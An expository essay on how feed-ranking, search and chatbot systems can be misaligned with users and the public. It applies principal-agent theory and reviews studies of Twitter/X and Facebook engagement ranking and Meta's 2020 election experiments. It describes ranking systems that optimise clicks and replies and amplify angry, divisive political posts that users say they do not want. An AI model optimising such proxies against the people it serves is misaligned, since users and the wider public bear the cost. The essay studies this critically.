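# Misaligned platform AI and democracy: operators, users and the public

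## Whom is a platform's AI supposed to serve, and what counts as a failure?

Feeds, search engines and chatbots select much of what citizens learn about politics. A feed is the stream of posts that a social media service such as Facebook or TikTok shows each user. A search engine ranks web pages in answer to a query, and a chatbot composes its own reply. Voters use them to find out who is standing, what the parties propose, how the government has performed and where to vote. Each runs on an AI system whose goals a company sets. The term *operator* covers both that company and the owner who controls it. *Platform AI* means the feed-ranking systems, search engines and chatbots that operators run for the public.

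An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour departs from the goals or interests that it ought to serve. For platform AI, the hardest part is deciding whose interests those are, because several parties have a claim on the same system. Operators need revenue, advertisers pay for attention, and users want news, amusement and contact with friends. People who never open the service also have a stake, because they live under governments that its users help to elect. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher LaCroix (2026) argues that the useful question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Economists have studied similar problems for half a century under the name of principal-agent theory.

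### Delegation and its costs

Social media feeds have more posts available than anyone could read, so users leave the selection to the operator, which leaves it to an AI system. The system scores each candidate post, often by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply or linger, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. People who use a search engine delegate the selection of pages in the same way, and people who use a chatbot also delegate the reading and summarising.

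Economists still use the definition of an agency relationship that Jensen and Meckling gave in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). One or more people, the *principals*, engage someone else, the *agent*, to perform a service on their behalf, and give the agent some authority to make decisions. If both sides pursue their own advantage, the agent will not always act in the principal's best interest. Jensen and Meckling were writing about the owners of a company and the managers who spend the owners' money, but they stressed that the problem arises wherever people cooperate. The user of a feed is a principal in this sense, and the operator is the agent. The operator is in turn the principal of its AI system, which counts as an agent only by extension.

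Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, trace this chain from user to company to algorithm. The user gives the company money, data or attention, and the company builds an algorithm that works for both of them, as a "double agent". Their example is an online shop that directs customers towards goods with a higher mark-up when other goods would suit them better. *AgentRecommender* (2026), a technical paper on recommendation software that users could run themselves, gives a similar example from video, where a system that maximises watch time may show a user video after video that keeps delaying its conclusion.

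Steering of this kind can last because users know less than operators do. The standard theory, as LaCroix summarises it, names three gaps. *Hidden action* means that the principal cannot observe whether the agent serves her faithfully. A feed's user, for example, sees the posts that appeared but not the ones the system ranked lower. *Hidden information* means that the principal cannot fully judge the agent's abilities or character before engaging it, as when a new user does not know how often a chatbot gets election rules wrong. *Non-verifiability* means that the principal may see that something went wrong but be unable to prove it to a court or a regulator.

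Closer inspection helps only up to a point. Companies keep their ranking rules secret, partly to stop people from gaming them. Most users could not read the code if they had it, and even the engineers cannot fully follow how a large machine-learning model reaches a decision. Dowding and Taylor add that perfect monitoring would defeat its own purpose, because a principal who checks everything might as well do the job herself. For example, a user who reviewed every post the feed left out would not need the feed.

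Jensen and Meckling therefore measured imperfect delegation by its *agency cost*, which is the sum of what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent (monitoring), what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and the harm from the remaining divergence (residual loss). Researchers who audit a feed do some of the monitoring on the users' behalf. An operator that pays for an outside audit bears a bonding cost. The hour a user spends on posts she would rather not have seen is part of the residual loss. Because monitoring and bonding take resources, almost any sensible arrangement will leave some residual loss, so its existence doesn't prove wrongdoing, and an imperfect feed may still serve its users better than no feed.

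### One system, several principals

The simplest models have one principal and one agent. Platform AI is closer to the case that *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses, in which a single agent's action affects several principals, who usually disagree about which action is best. In the model, each principal *j*, without consulting the others, offers the agent a payment schedule *yʲ*, which sets a payment for every possible outcome. The agent cares only about the total, *y* = *y*¹ + *y*² + … + *yᴶ*, and chooses accordingly.

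Bernheim and Whinston proved that when several principals try to influence one agent, they collectively pay the least that could have induced whatever action the agent takes, though that action may still be the wrong one. Principals who act separately do as well as a united group only if the group could have obtained the ideal action for what it would cost if nothing were hidden. Where hidden action already causes losses, the principals' lack of coordination adds to them. Advertisers, shareholders, users and governments are in roughly this position when they all try to influence one ranking system that none of them can fully observe.

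The total *y* also implies that the interest of a citizen who does not use the service has no weight in the operator's calculation unless somebody else puts it there. Advertisers offer money, users offer attention, and governments can threaten fines, but she offers the operator nothing, even though she is a principal of her own government. Bernheim and Whinston assumed that any single principal could make the agent give up the job altogether by offering bad enough terms. No individual user has that power over a large platform, so the model, if anything, overstates users' influence.

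Some principals may also be invisible to the others. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call developers, platform companies and advertisers "shadow principals" when their aims shape an AI system that the user believes works for her alone. They note that search engines and social media had this problem long before chatbots. They add that the better a system serves its user, the more she trusts and depends on it, and the more vulnerable she is if its conduct changes.

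Good intentions do not settle the matter, because an operator can steer an AI system only towards something that it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, took up a dispute about whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression. The model bears the critics out under certain conditions. With two tasks, a teacher's pay takes the form

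*w* = *β* + *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂,

where *β* is a fixed wage, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are measured results, and *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the bonus rates. If nobody can measure the second task there is no *x*₂ to reward, and *α*₂ is in effect zero. When the teacher's cost depends only on total effort, a higher *α*₁ draws effort out of the second task and into the first. A bonus for one activity therefore becomes less attractive the harder it is to measure the others, and the best contract can be a flat wage with no bonus at all.

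An operator can count clicks, replies and minutes within seconds. It has no comparable measure of whether users ended an election campaign better informed, or whether a month of online quarrels left a town more divided. Space at the top of the screen is the scarce resource here, rather than a worker's effort, so a post that wins clicks takes the place of one that would have informed users. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies still apply in principle. Weaker rewards for the measurable task would mean a smaller weight on clicks. Separate agents for tasks that are easier and harder to measure would mean a separate system for election information. Outright restrictions, which they favoured where rewards would mislead, would mean fixed rules about what the ranking may do.

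### Three kinds of failure

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, applied this way of thinking to AI and distinguished two kinds of alignment that much earlier writing had blurred together. An AI system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to others. It has *social alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

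In two of their examples, a fictional developer named Mark builds a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network and increases political polarization. In the first, he finds out and does not change course. Social alignment has failed, because the system did what he wanted but harmed society. In the second, he is dismayed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and did not foresee the side effect, so direct alignment has failed. Users could see identical posts in both versions, so an outsider who studies only the output cannot tell which kind of failure has occurred. Evidence about an operator's knowledge and intentions therefore matters as well as audits of its product.

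LaCroix identifies three sources of misalignment: the objectives, when a measurable stand-in fails to capture the real goal; the information, when people cannot observe or verify what the system does; and the choice of principals, when the system serves one group at the expense of another. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others, so a transparent system that works as designed can still serve the wrong people.

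Neither scheme is quite fine enough for elections. LaCroix puts companies and end users together as "shareholders" in a system, as against the wider set of "stakeholders" whom it affects. Korinek and Balwit count a manipulated customer among the victims of an externality, alongside society at large. But a platform can profit at its users' expense, and it can also please its users at the expense of their neighbours, and these call for different remedies. Keeping operator, users and the rest of the public apart gives three kinds of failure:

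- **Conflict of interest:** the AI does what the operator wants, against the interest of users.
- **Specification failure:** the AI does something that the operator did not want either.
- **Externality:** operator and user are both content, but other people bear a cost.

To put numbers on these differences, suppose that an operator can rank political posts in three ways before an election, and that each ranking has a known value for the operator, its users and everyone else.

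| Ranking | Operator revenue | User benefit | Public benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| Y | 8 | 9 | 5 | 22 |
| Z | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |

Left to itself, the operator picks X. Users receive 6 instead of the 9 they could have had, a loss of 3 due to the conflict of interest. The public receives 2 instead of a possible 8, a loss of 6. If the operator served its users perfectly, it would choose Y and the users' loss would disappear, but the public would still receive 3 less than under Z. That remaining loss is a pure externality, which greater loyalty to users cannot remove.

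In a specification failure, the operator sincerely aims for Y but trains its system on clicks, because it can count them, and gets X. Users and the public suffer exactly as they did under the conflict of interest, but the remedy is better measurement rather than a change in the operator's incentives. Errors can also hurt the operator and help everyone else. An operator that wants X and gets Z by mistake loses 4, while its users gain 1 and the public gains 6. Dowding and Taylor make the general point that errors in systems too complex to understand will sometimes hurt the user and sometimes the company.

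If the scores were euros, users and the operator could strike a bargain. Moving from X to Y costs the operator 2 and brings users 3, so a payment of 2.50 would leave both better off. In the idealised theory, as LaCroix notes, a principal who knows as much as the agent can write such a contract even when their goals diverge. Hidden action prevents it here, because users who cannot tell Y from X on their screens could not check that they got what they paid for. An audit could solve this, but the deal would be worthwhile only if the audit cost less than 1 euro, the total gain from the move.

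### Objections to the framework

Software may have no interests of its own, which would make "agent" partly a figure of speech. LaCroix largely accepts this. A human agent brings values to the job, whereas an AI system has the objective its developers gave it, and problems arise because an objective cannot be stated completely and correctly. Dowding and Taylor likewise assume that the algorithms they discuss optimise their objectives without forming or concealing preferences, and they leave more general forms of AI aside. Such an algorithm cannot take advantage of a user's ignorance, though the company that deploys it can. The three kinds of failure can still occur, because none of them requires the AI to want anything, but the choice of remedy changes. Fines and rewards act on operators, while the AI system itself needs a better objective and better tests.

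The operator, too, is less like a single person than the word suggests. Jensen and Meckling warned against treating a firm as an individual with motives, because its conduct, like a market price, results from a process that balances many people's conflicting aims. Saying that an operator "wants" something is shorthand for the outcome of that process, and is most accurate when one owner controls the company.

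"Society" is harder still to treat as a principal. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that majority preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under a few mild conditions, no method short of dictatorship always turns individual rankings into a consistent social ranking. LaCroix adds that the set of values everyone shares shrinks towards nothing as more people are included, apart from abstractions such as fairness, which are too vague to program.

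People who agreed on the scores could still disagree about how to rank X, Y and Z. In the example, a rule that adds up all benefits favours Y over Z, by 22 to 21. A rule that protects whoever is worst off, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, favours Z, because its lowest score is 6 and Y's is 5. Both rules, however, put X last. Korinek and Balwit rely on this kind of partial agreement. By their definition, a system violates social alignment only when it contradicts a preference that society generally shares, and where society is divided there may be no right answer. In elections, hardly anyone thinks voters should receive a false polling date, but people disagree sharply about what a balanced mix of political posts would contain. A claim of public harm is therefore stronger when it concerns a false polling date than when it concerns the mix of posts.

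The remaining objection is that users can leave. If one operator insists on something users dislike, a rival can offer an alternative and take its customers, which should reduce the conflict of interest without legal intervention. Dowding and Taylor also put their hopes in a real choice among algorithms, supported by reviewers, auditors and certifying bodies like those that let passengers trust an airline without understanding its aircraft. But they argue by analogy and have no data on how many users switch or why.

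Choice works only if users can tell the alternatives apart. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) models a personal software assistant that collects recommendations from competing platforms. If the assistant cannot judge the platforms' credibility, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the highest possible relevance for its own items, so the claims are uninformative. The assistant can learn which platforms to believe, but slowly, because each transaction tests only the one item the user consumed, and the learning required grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Political information is harder to judge than, say, a film, because a voter may never discover what a feed left out. Stocker and Lehr add that growing dependence on an AI system can lock users in.

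Competition has another limit, which better information would not remove. In the example, competition pushes operators from X to Y but no further, because a platform that offered Z would give its users 7 while a rival gave them 9, and it would lose them. The freedom to leave therefore gives users some protection against operators, but it does not protect the rest of the public from a service that users like.

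Much of the best evidence on how large such losses are in practice comes from randomised experiments. Researchers assign people at random to, say, one feed or another, so any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the feed. Studies often state the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2 points, enough to move a person from the exact middle of a bell-shaped distribution to above about 54 per cent of the others.

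## Why do feeds built for engagement show political posts that users say they do not want?

Facebook, TikTok and X have all used *engagement-based ranking*, which scores posts by predicted reactions. This method infers what people want from their behaviour. These *revealed preferences* often agree with *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want when asked. But a political post that infuriates a reader may draw a reply from her even though she would rather not have seen it, and a system that counts the reply as interest will show her more posts like it.

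### How a post earns its place

The documentation for *x algorithm*, the ranking code that X (Twitter until July 2023) has made public, sets out the usual sequence. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model predicts how likely this particular user is to react in various ways. The list that the trade site PPC Land gives includes likes, replies, reposts and clicks, as well as unwelcome reactions such as blocks and reports. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

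*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₙpₙ*,

where *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction and *w* is its weight. Finally, it sorts the posts by score, highest first.

Suppose a feed ranks posts by only two reactions, with a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, whether the reply is thanks or an insult. A calm post about a council budget has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. An angry post about the same budget is less likely to get a like (0.06) but more likely to get a reply (0.05), so it scores 0.06 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.56 and the feed shows it first.

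Suppose the operator now surveys some of its users, trains the model to predict which users would answer "I want more of this", and gives that prediction a weight of 2.

| Post | Like | Reply | Score | "I want more of this" | Score with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 1.40 |
| Angry | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 1.16 |

The order reverses, but it would not have with a survey weight below 1.2. An operator can therefore truthfully say that its ranking includes surveys even when they don't change which of these posts comes first. The reply weight matters just as much. If a reply counted the same as a like, the two posts would tie at 0.11, and any higher reply weight puts the angry post ahead.

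Real weights can be just as lopsided. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's code, gives 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, the same ratio as in the example. The full system combines about sixty predictions and then adjusts the total, for instance by multiplying the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75. When X released code in January 2026, researchers objected that it did not offer the transparency they needed, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade report whose title means that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X still held back the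 systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

These weights multiply predicted probabilities, so a post doesn't gain ten likes' worth of score each time somebody replies to it. JOPR adds that rare reactions need large weights to have any influence on the total, which is one reason replies outweigh likes. A high reply weight is therefore weak evidence that the operator wants arguments, but it does give an advantage to posts likely to start them.

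### What users said about their own feeds

Twitter's formula favoured replies even more heavily in March 2023. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the company's published notes gave a reply the same weight as 27 retweets or 54 likes. A month earlier, Milli, Carroll and colleagues had audited the feed by asking 806 American users about the posts it chose for them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

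A browser extension copied the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each participant, keeping them hidden as it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed, which made up a *chronological feed* with no ranking by prediction. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. Because each person rated both feeds, differences between people could not explain the results. Participants' choice of accounts to follow could not fully explain the results either, since the chronological feed already reflected that choice.

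The engagement-based feed contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the chronological feed did, by 0.24 standard deviations. Its political posts expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and readers said that these posts left them feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts, and the results were similar.

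Overall, users valued the posts that the ranking selected slightly more than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued the political posts it selected less, by 0.18 standard deviations. This gap is small (on a bell-shaped scale, it would move a typical post to below about 57 per cent of the others), but it means that a system that is supposed to find what people want did worse on politics than a list of the newest posts, which makes no predictions.

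The study's paid online participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general, and answering questions about twenty posts in a row differs from normal scrolling. The study also covers Twitter only as it was in February 2023. A more recent audit had a similar result. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes work by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in two of each person's feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The paper, as 404 Media quotes it, found that posts from followed accounts did reflect users' values, so the mismatch came from how the algorithm selected posts.

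Users' values are a less direct measure of what they want to see than the question Milli and colleagues asked. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that feeds ranked by users' values differ substantially from engagement-driven ones, but it warns that what people want to see may not match their personal values. For example, a modest person may enjoy posts by boastful athletes. The 2026 audit therefore supports Milli and colleagues' finding but does not exactly replicate it.

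X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that the result was out of date. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he agrees that the prediction of replies had contributed most to "ragebait", or posts that attract attention by making people angry. He says that X boosted that prediction for friends' posts in July 2026 and that ragebait fell sharply. JOPR found the change in the code, where the reply weight for two users' original posts rises from 5 to 20 if they follow each other.

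With X's weights for likes and replies, the calm post in the example scores 0.10 and the angry one 0.28. If the calm post comes from a friend and the angry one from a stranger, the scores become 0.25 and 0.21, and the calm post ranks higher. If both come from friends, the angry post ranks higher by 1.03 to 0.25, a wider margin than in the first case. The boost could well reduce ragebait from strangers, as Bier claims, but it also rewards friends for quarrelling. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October 2026 Musk, X's owner, announced two further changes meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

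### Which losses fall on users, and which on others?

If an operator gains by showing users political posts they would rather not see, that suggests a conflict of interest. Twitter probably did gain, since its own randomised tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, showed that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one.

To see what a more loyal agent would have shown, the researchers took the roughly twenty posts each participant had rated and picked the ten that the participant most wanted. These posts were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-based feed. But most of the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and posts attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before, and the two feeds did not differ detectably in their effect on how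 readers felt about either side.

Abusive political posts in a feed can reflect two kinds of failure that look the same on screen. When a user sees abuse of her own party that she did not want, she is the one harmed, and ranking by stated preferences would reduce that harm. When she is happy to read abuse of the other party and the operator is happy to supply it, neither has a complaint. The harm falls on the people under attack, and perhaps on everyone who shares a government with both camps. Ranking by stated preferences would leave this externality in place, and could even add to it, because removing the other side's posts would mean each camp heard less from the other.

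The split is rough, because the engagement-based feed had already selected about half of the posts available for the exercise. Users might have welcomed polite posts by opponents if the pool had contained more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that took posts a user wanted equally and ranked those without hostility towards the other side first. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Because the variant only chose between posts that the user rated the same, it may be possible to remove some of the harm to others with little loss to the user.

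### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In one important case, internal documents also record what the operator knew and intended. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed a large collection of the company's documents in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used such records to reconstruct a change that Facebook made to its main feed in 2018.

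In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing. He expected people to spend less time on the service as a result, but said the time would be more valuable. According to the documents, the company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

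Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions". An internal points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text, with multipliers that depended on how closely the people were connected. An angry face therefore counted five times as much as a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that a reaction was a sign of a greater emotional impression.

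Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had decreased. Company researchers found that false and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that his most divisive articles now did best and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad content. He was hardly neutral, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's data scientists also raised his complaint in a memo.

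European political parties made the same complaint. In April 2019, after a research trip to the European Union, Facebook staff reported that the social media team of an unnamed Polish party had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative, and that the team attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told them that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

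Independent data only partly support this. The Washington Post commissioned an analysis of Polish parties' public posts. According to its report, carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), negative messages became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, then in opposition, seems to have turned more negative earlier, in 2015, when it lost an election, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere. The evidence that Facebook users rewarded attacks is therefore stronger than the evidence that the algorithm made parties more aggressive.

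If parties did respond in this way, the harm would reach people who never use Facebook, who would also have to choose among parties that had learned to attack. A comparison of two feeds at a single moment, such as the Twitter audit, cannot detect this effect. Once politicians write angrier posts, these also appear in the chronological feed, and the difference between the two feeds shrinks even as both get worse. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that long-term effects on content may be larger than the ones they measured.

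Facebook's staff proposed several remedies. One part of the formula raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it again further down a chain of reshares. Weakening this part reduced the spread of false content in early tests, and in spring 2020 Facebook weakened it for civic and health posts. When an internal team proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but did not want the change if it materially reduced the interactions Facebook was targeting, according to an April memo by the team's leader, Anna Stepanov. Facebook did go ahead with other fixes, lowering the weight of the angry-face reaction in stages until it reached zero by October 2020. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts.

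Facebook's feed seems to have failed in two ways. In 2018 Facebook wanted to encourage conversations that people would find meaningful, but it counted comments because they were measurable, and the result was quarrels. That was largely a specification failure, although Facebook also wanted to revive engagement from the start. By April 2020 its leaders knew about the side effects and had a partial remedy, but they limited its use to protect engagement. From then on the failure was closer to a conflict of interest. Facebook thus resembled both versions of Korinek and Balwit's fictional Mark, in a mixture that changed over time and varied between departments.

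Facebook rejected the accusation that it promoted anger for profit. Zuckerberg called the idea illogical, because advertisers do not want their ads next to angry content. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Another representative, Dani Lever, argued that polarization would be rising wherever Facebook was popular if Facebook were its chief cause. These points count against the claim that Facebook created the divisions, but they do not address the narrower complaint that its ranking rewarded attacks. The company came close to agreeing with that complaint when Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said it had made the 2021 change because the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

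### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of engagement-based ranking can point out that people choose whom to follow, and that many choose partisans. Later studies of YouTube, reviewed by Milli and colleagues, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, rather than through the recommendations that critics had blamed. This suggests that many viewers were looking for such material. The Twitter audit partly accounted for users' choices by comparing posts with those from accounts that the same person followed. But over months, people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so the ranking also affects whom they follow.

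Users' behaviour is also evidence of what they want. Across all subjects, users slightly preferred the posts Twitter's predictions selected to a list of the newest posts, although that is a low standard to beat. Ranking formulas also count signs of displeasure. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet". That tap is close to a stated preference, and it lets users correct the system. But Milli and colleagues observe that platforms rarely receive such signals, so clicks and replies decide most of the ranking.

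Operators also consider more than clicks when they set their weights. When Facebook designed its 2018 formula, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, the broadcaster KEYT reports. Platforms also run long tests to see whether users keep coming back, on the theory that people will leave a service that makes them miserable. Facebook staff made this argument in the April 2019 report, which compared outrage to fast food, profitable in the short term but bad for the business later.

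Retention is a better measure than clicks, but it still measures behaviour, and people may return to a feed they dislike because their friends, or the news they need, are there. Milli and colleagues had expected tests for retention to favour posts that left users happier and less angry, anxious or sad. This was the only one of their five hypotheses that failed. The engagement-based feed made readers slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Similarly, daily use of Facebook improved in the summer of 2018, while users told the company that their feeds had got worse. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment, also found that X's algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted political opinions.

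A more basic objection is that what people say they want may be a less reliable guide than what they do. People like to think of themselves as readers of serious news, and may say so whatever they enjoy. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to get around this by asking 20 young American adults to design a feed for an invented person. The researchers chose only people who said they wanted high-quality information but had engaged with posts from unreliable sources, so the study cannot show how common that gap is. The participants built feeds that balanced accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance. These feeds were of higher quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and the participants considered them more satisfying. The study suggests that people's stated preferences are at least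 partly sincere, and that they include entertainment.

Asking people what they want is also harder than the survey term in the example suggests. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described their ideal feed to an interviewing system, which drew out preferences they had not written down beforehand, and they approved these preferences. They still did not prefer the feeds built from these interviews to a simpler baseline. The interviews produced longer lists of wishes but did not establish which mattered most, so the ranking could give weight to minor wishes at the expense of the few things a user cared about. The researchers have since added a step in which users put their preferences in order.

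## Does the feed algorithm change political opinions?

Researchers have used randomised experiments to test whether feeds change political opinions, because auditing what a feed shows cannot establish its effect on opinions. Some experiments replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, some moved or removed particular kinds of post, and others paid people to stay off the service. Most found no measurable change in political attitudes. The main exceptions are two experiments on X.

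### The 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram

For several years the main evidence came from trials that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 American presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed from late September to late December, while a control group kept the algorithmic feed.

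Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources on both services, and reduced uncivil language on Facebook. People also spent much less time on the two services and, according to Fortune (2023), more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites instead. But the researchers detected no effect on participants' political attitudes or on *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

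This null result is hard to interpret because the chronological feed changed several things at once. It showed people less incivility, which might have calmed them, but more untrustworthy content, which might have misled them, and these effects could have cancelled out. Those who moved to TikTok or YouTube also still saw content chosen by an algorithm.

Other trials in the same project changed one part of the feed at a time. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut by about a third what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources, meaning friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), which covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram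 users, researchers removed political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election and also found no detectable effects. Most presidential adverts had gone to the parties' own supporters, who needed little persuading.

The project's most recent study, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), found that most people saw little from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, gives the details in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Such sources supplied 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23 per cent of users received nearly 80 per cent of the material. For three months the researchers removed it from the feeds of half of almost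 16,000 volunteers, which cut exposure by about 70 per cent. Ten outcomes, including belief in false claims and polarization, did not change, even for the heaviest consumers, though the estimates for that group are less precise.

Rizoiu praises the study but doubts some of the conclusions people may draw from it. The trial removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only once Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice, so misleading material they missed stayed in both groups' feeds. The result is good evidence that removing sources flagged at least twice changes little over three months, but weaker evidence about misleading content in general.

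David Lazer, a political scientist who worked on four of the project's papers, told Fortune that the algorithms help users by "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined to do". On that view, people with settled opinions pick out what suits them from any feed, so changing the ranking has little influence on them.

### Meta's emergency measures

Around early November 2020, while several of these trials were running, Meta changed the algorithm the control groups were using. It introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures in response to false claims of voter fraud. Meta aimed to slow the spread of viral posts and increase moderation of inflammatory ones, according to Tech Policy Press's *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*.

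In a letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the paper on the chronological-feed trial, published in the same journal, did not report that the usual ranking had changed partway through. Guess and colleagues had accepted a different limitation, that another alternative to the usual ranking might have given different results. An editorial in *Science* agreed that the change might have affected the paper's conclusions, according to *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a Wall Street Journal report reposted on Slashdot.

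The dispute is mainly about content. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which makes the algorithm appear to filter out misinformation. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent after the election, probably because of the emergency measures.

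The algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content was 41 per cent lower than the chronological feed's, but a rough calculation suggests that without the measures it might have been only about 22 per cent lower. This assumes that the measures cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the trial and did not affect the chronological feed. If the chronological share is set at 100, the algorithmic share was 59, and without the measures it would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. The measures covered only about the second half of the trial, so the calculation may overstate their effect. But Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of that effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

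It is less clear what the dispute means for opinions. The measures removed untrustworthy content from one group's feed, which widened the difference between the groups and should have made any effect of such content easier to detect. But they also limited inflammatory posts in the algorithmic feed. If Facebook's normal ranking polarizes people by showing them such posts, the trial could have missed that effect because it ran while Meta was limiting them. Outside researchers cannot settle the matter, because Meta has not disclosed when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

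### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's permission because X let every user choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. About 76 per cent were on the algorithmic feed, the default, and the rest were on the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid participants to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

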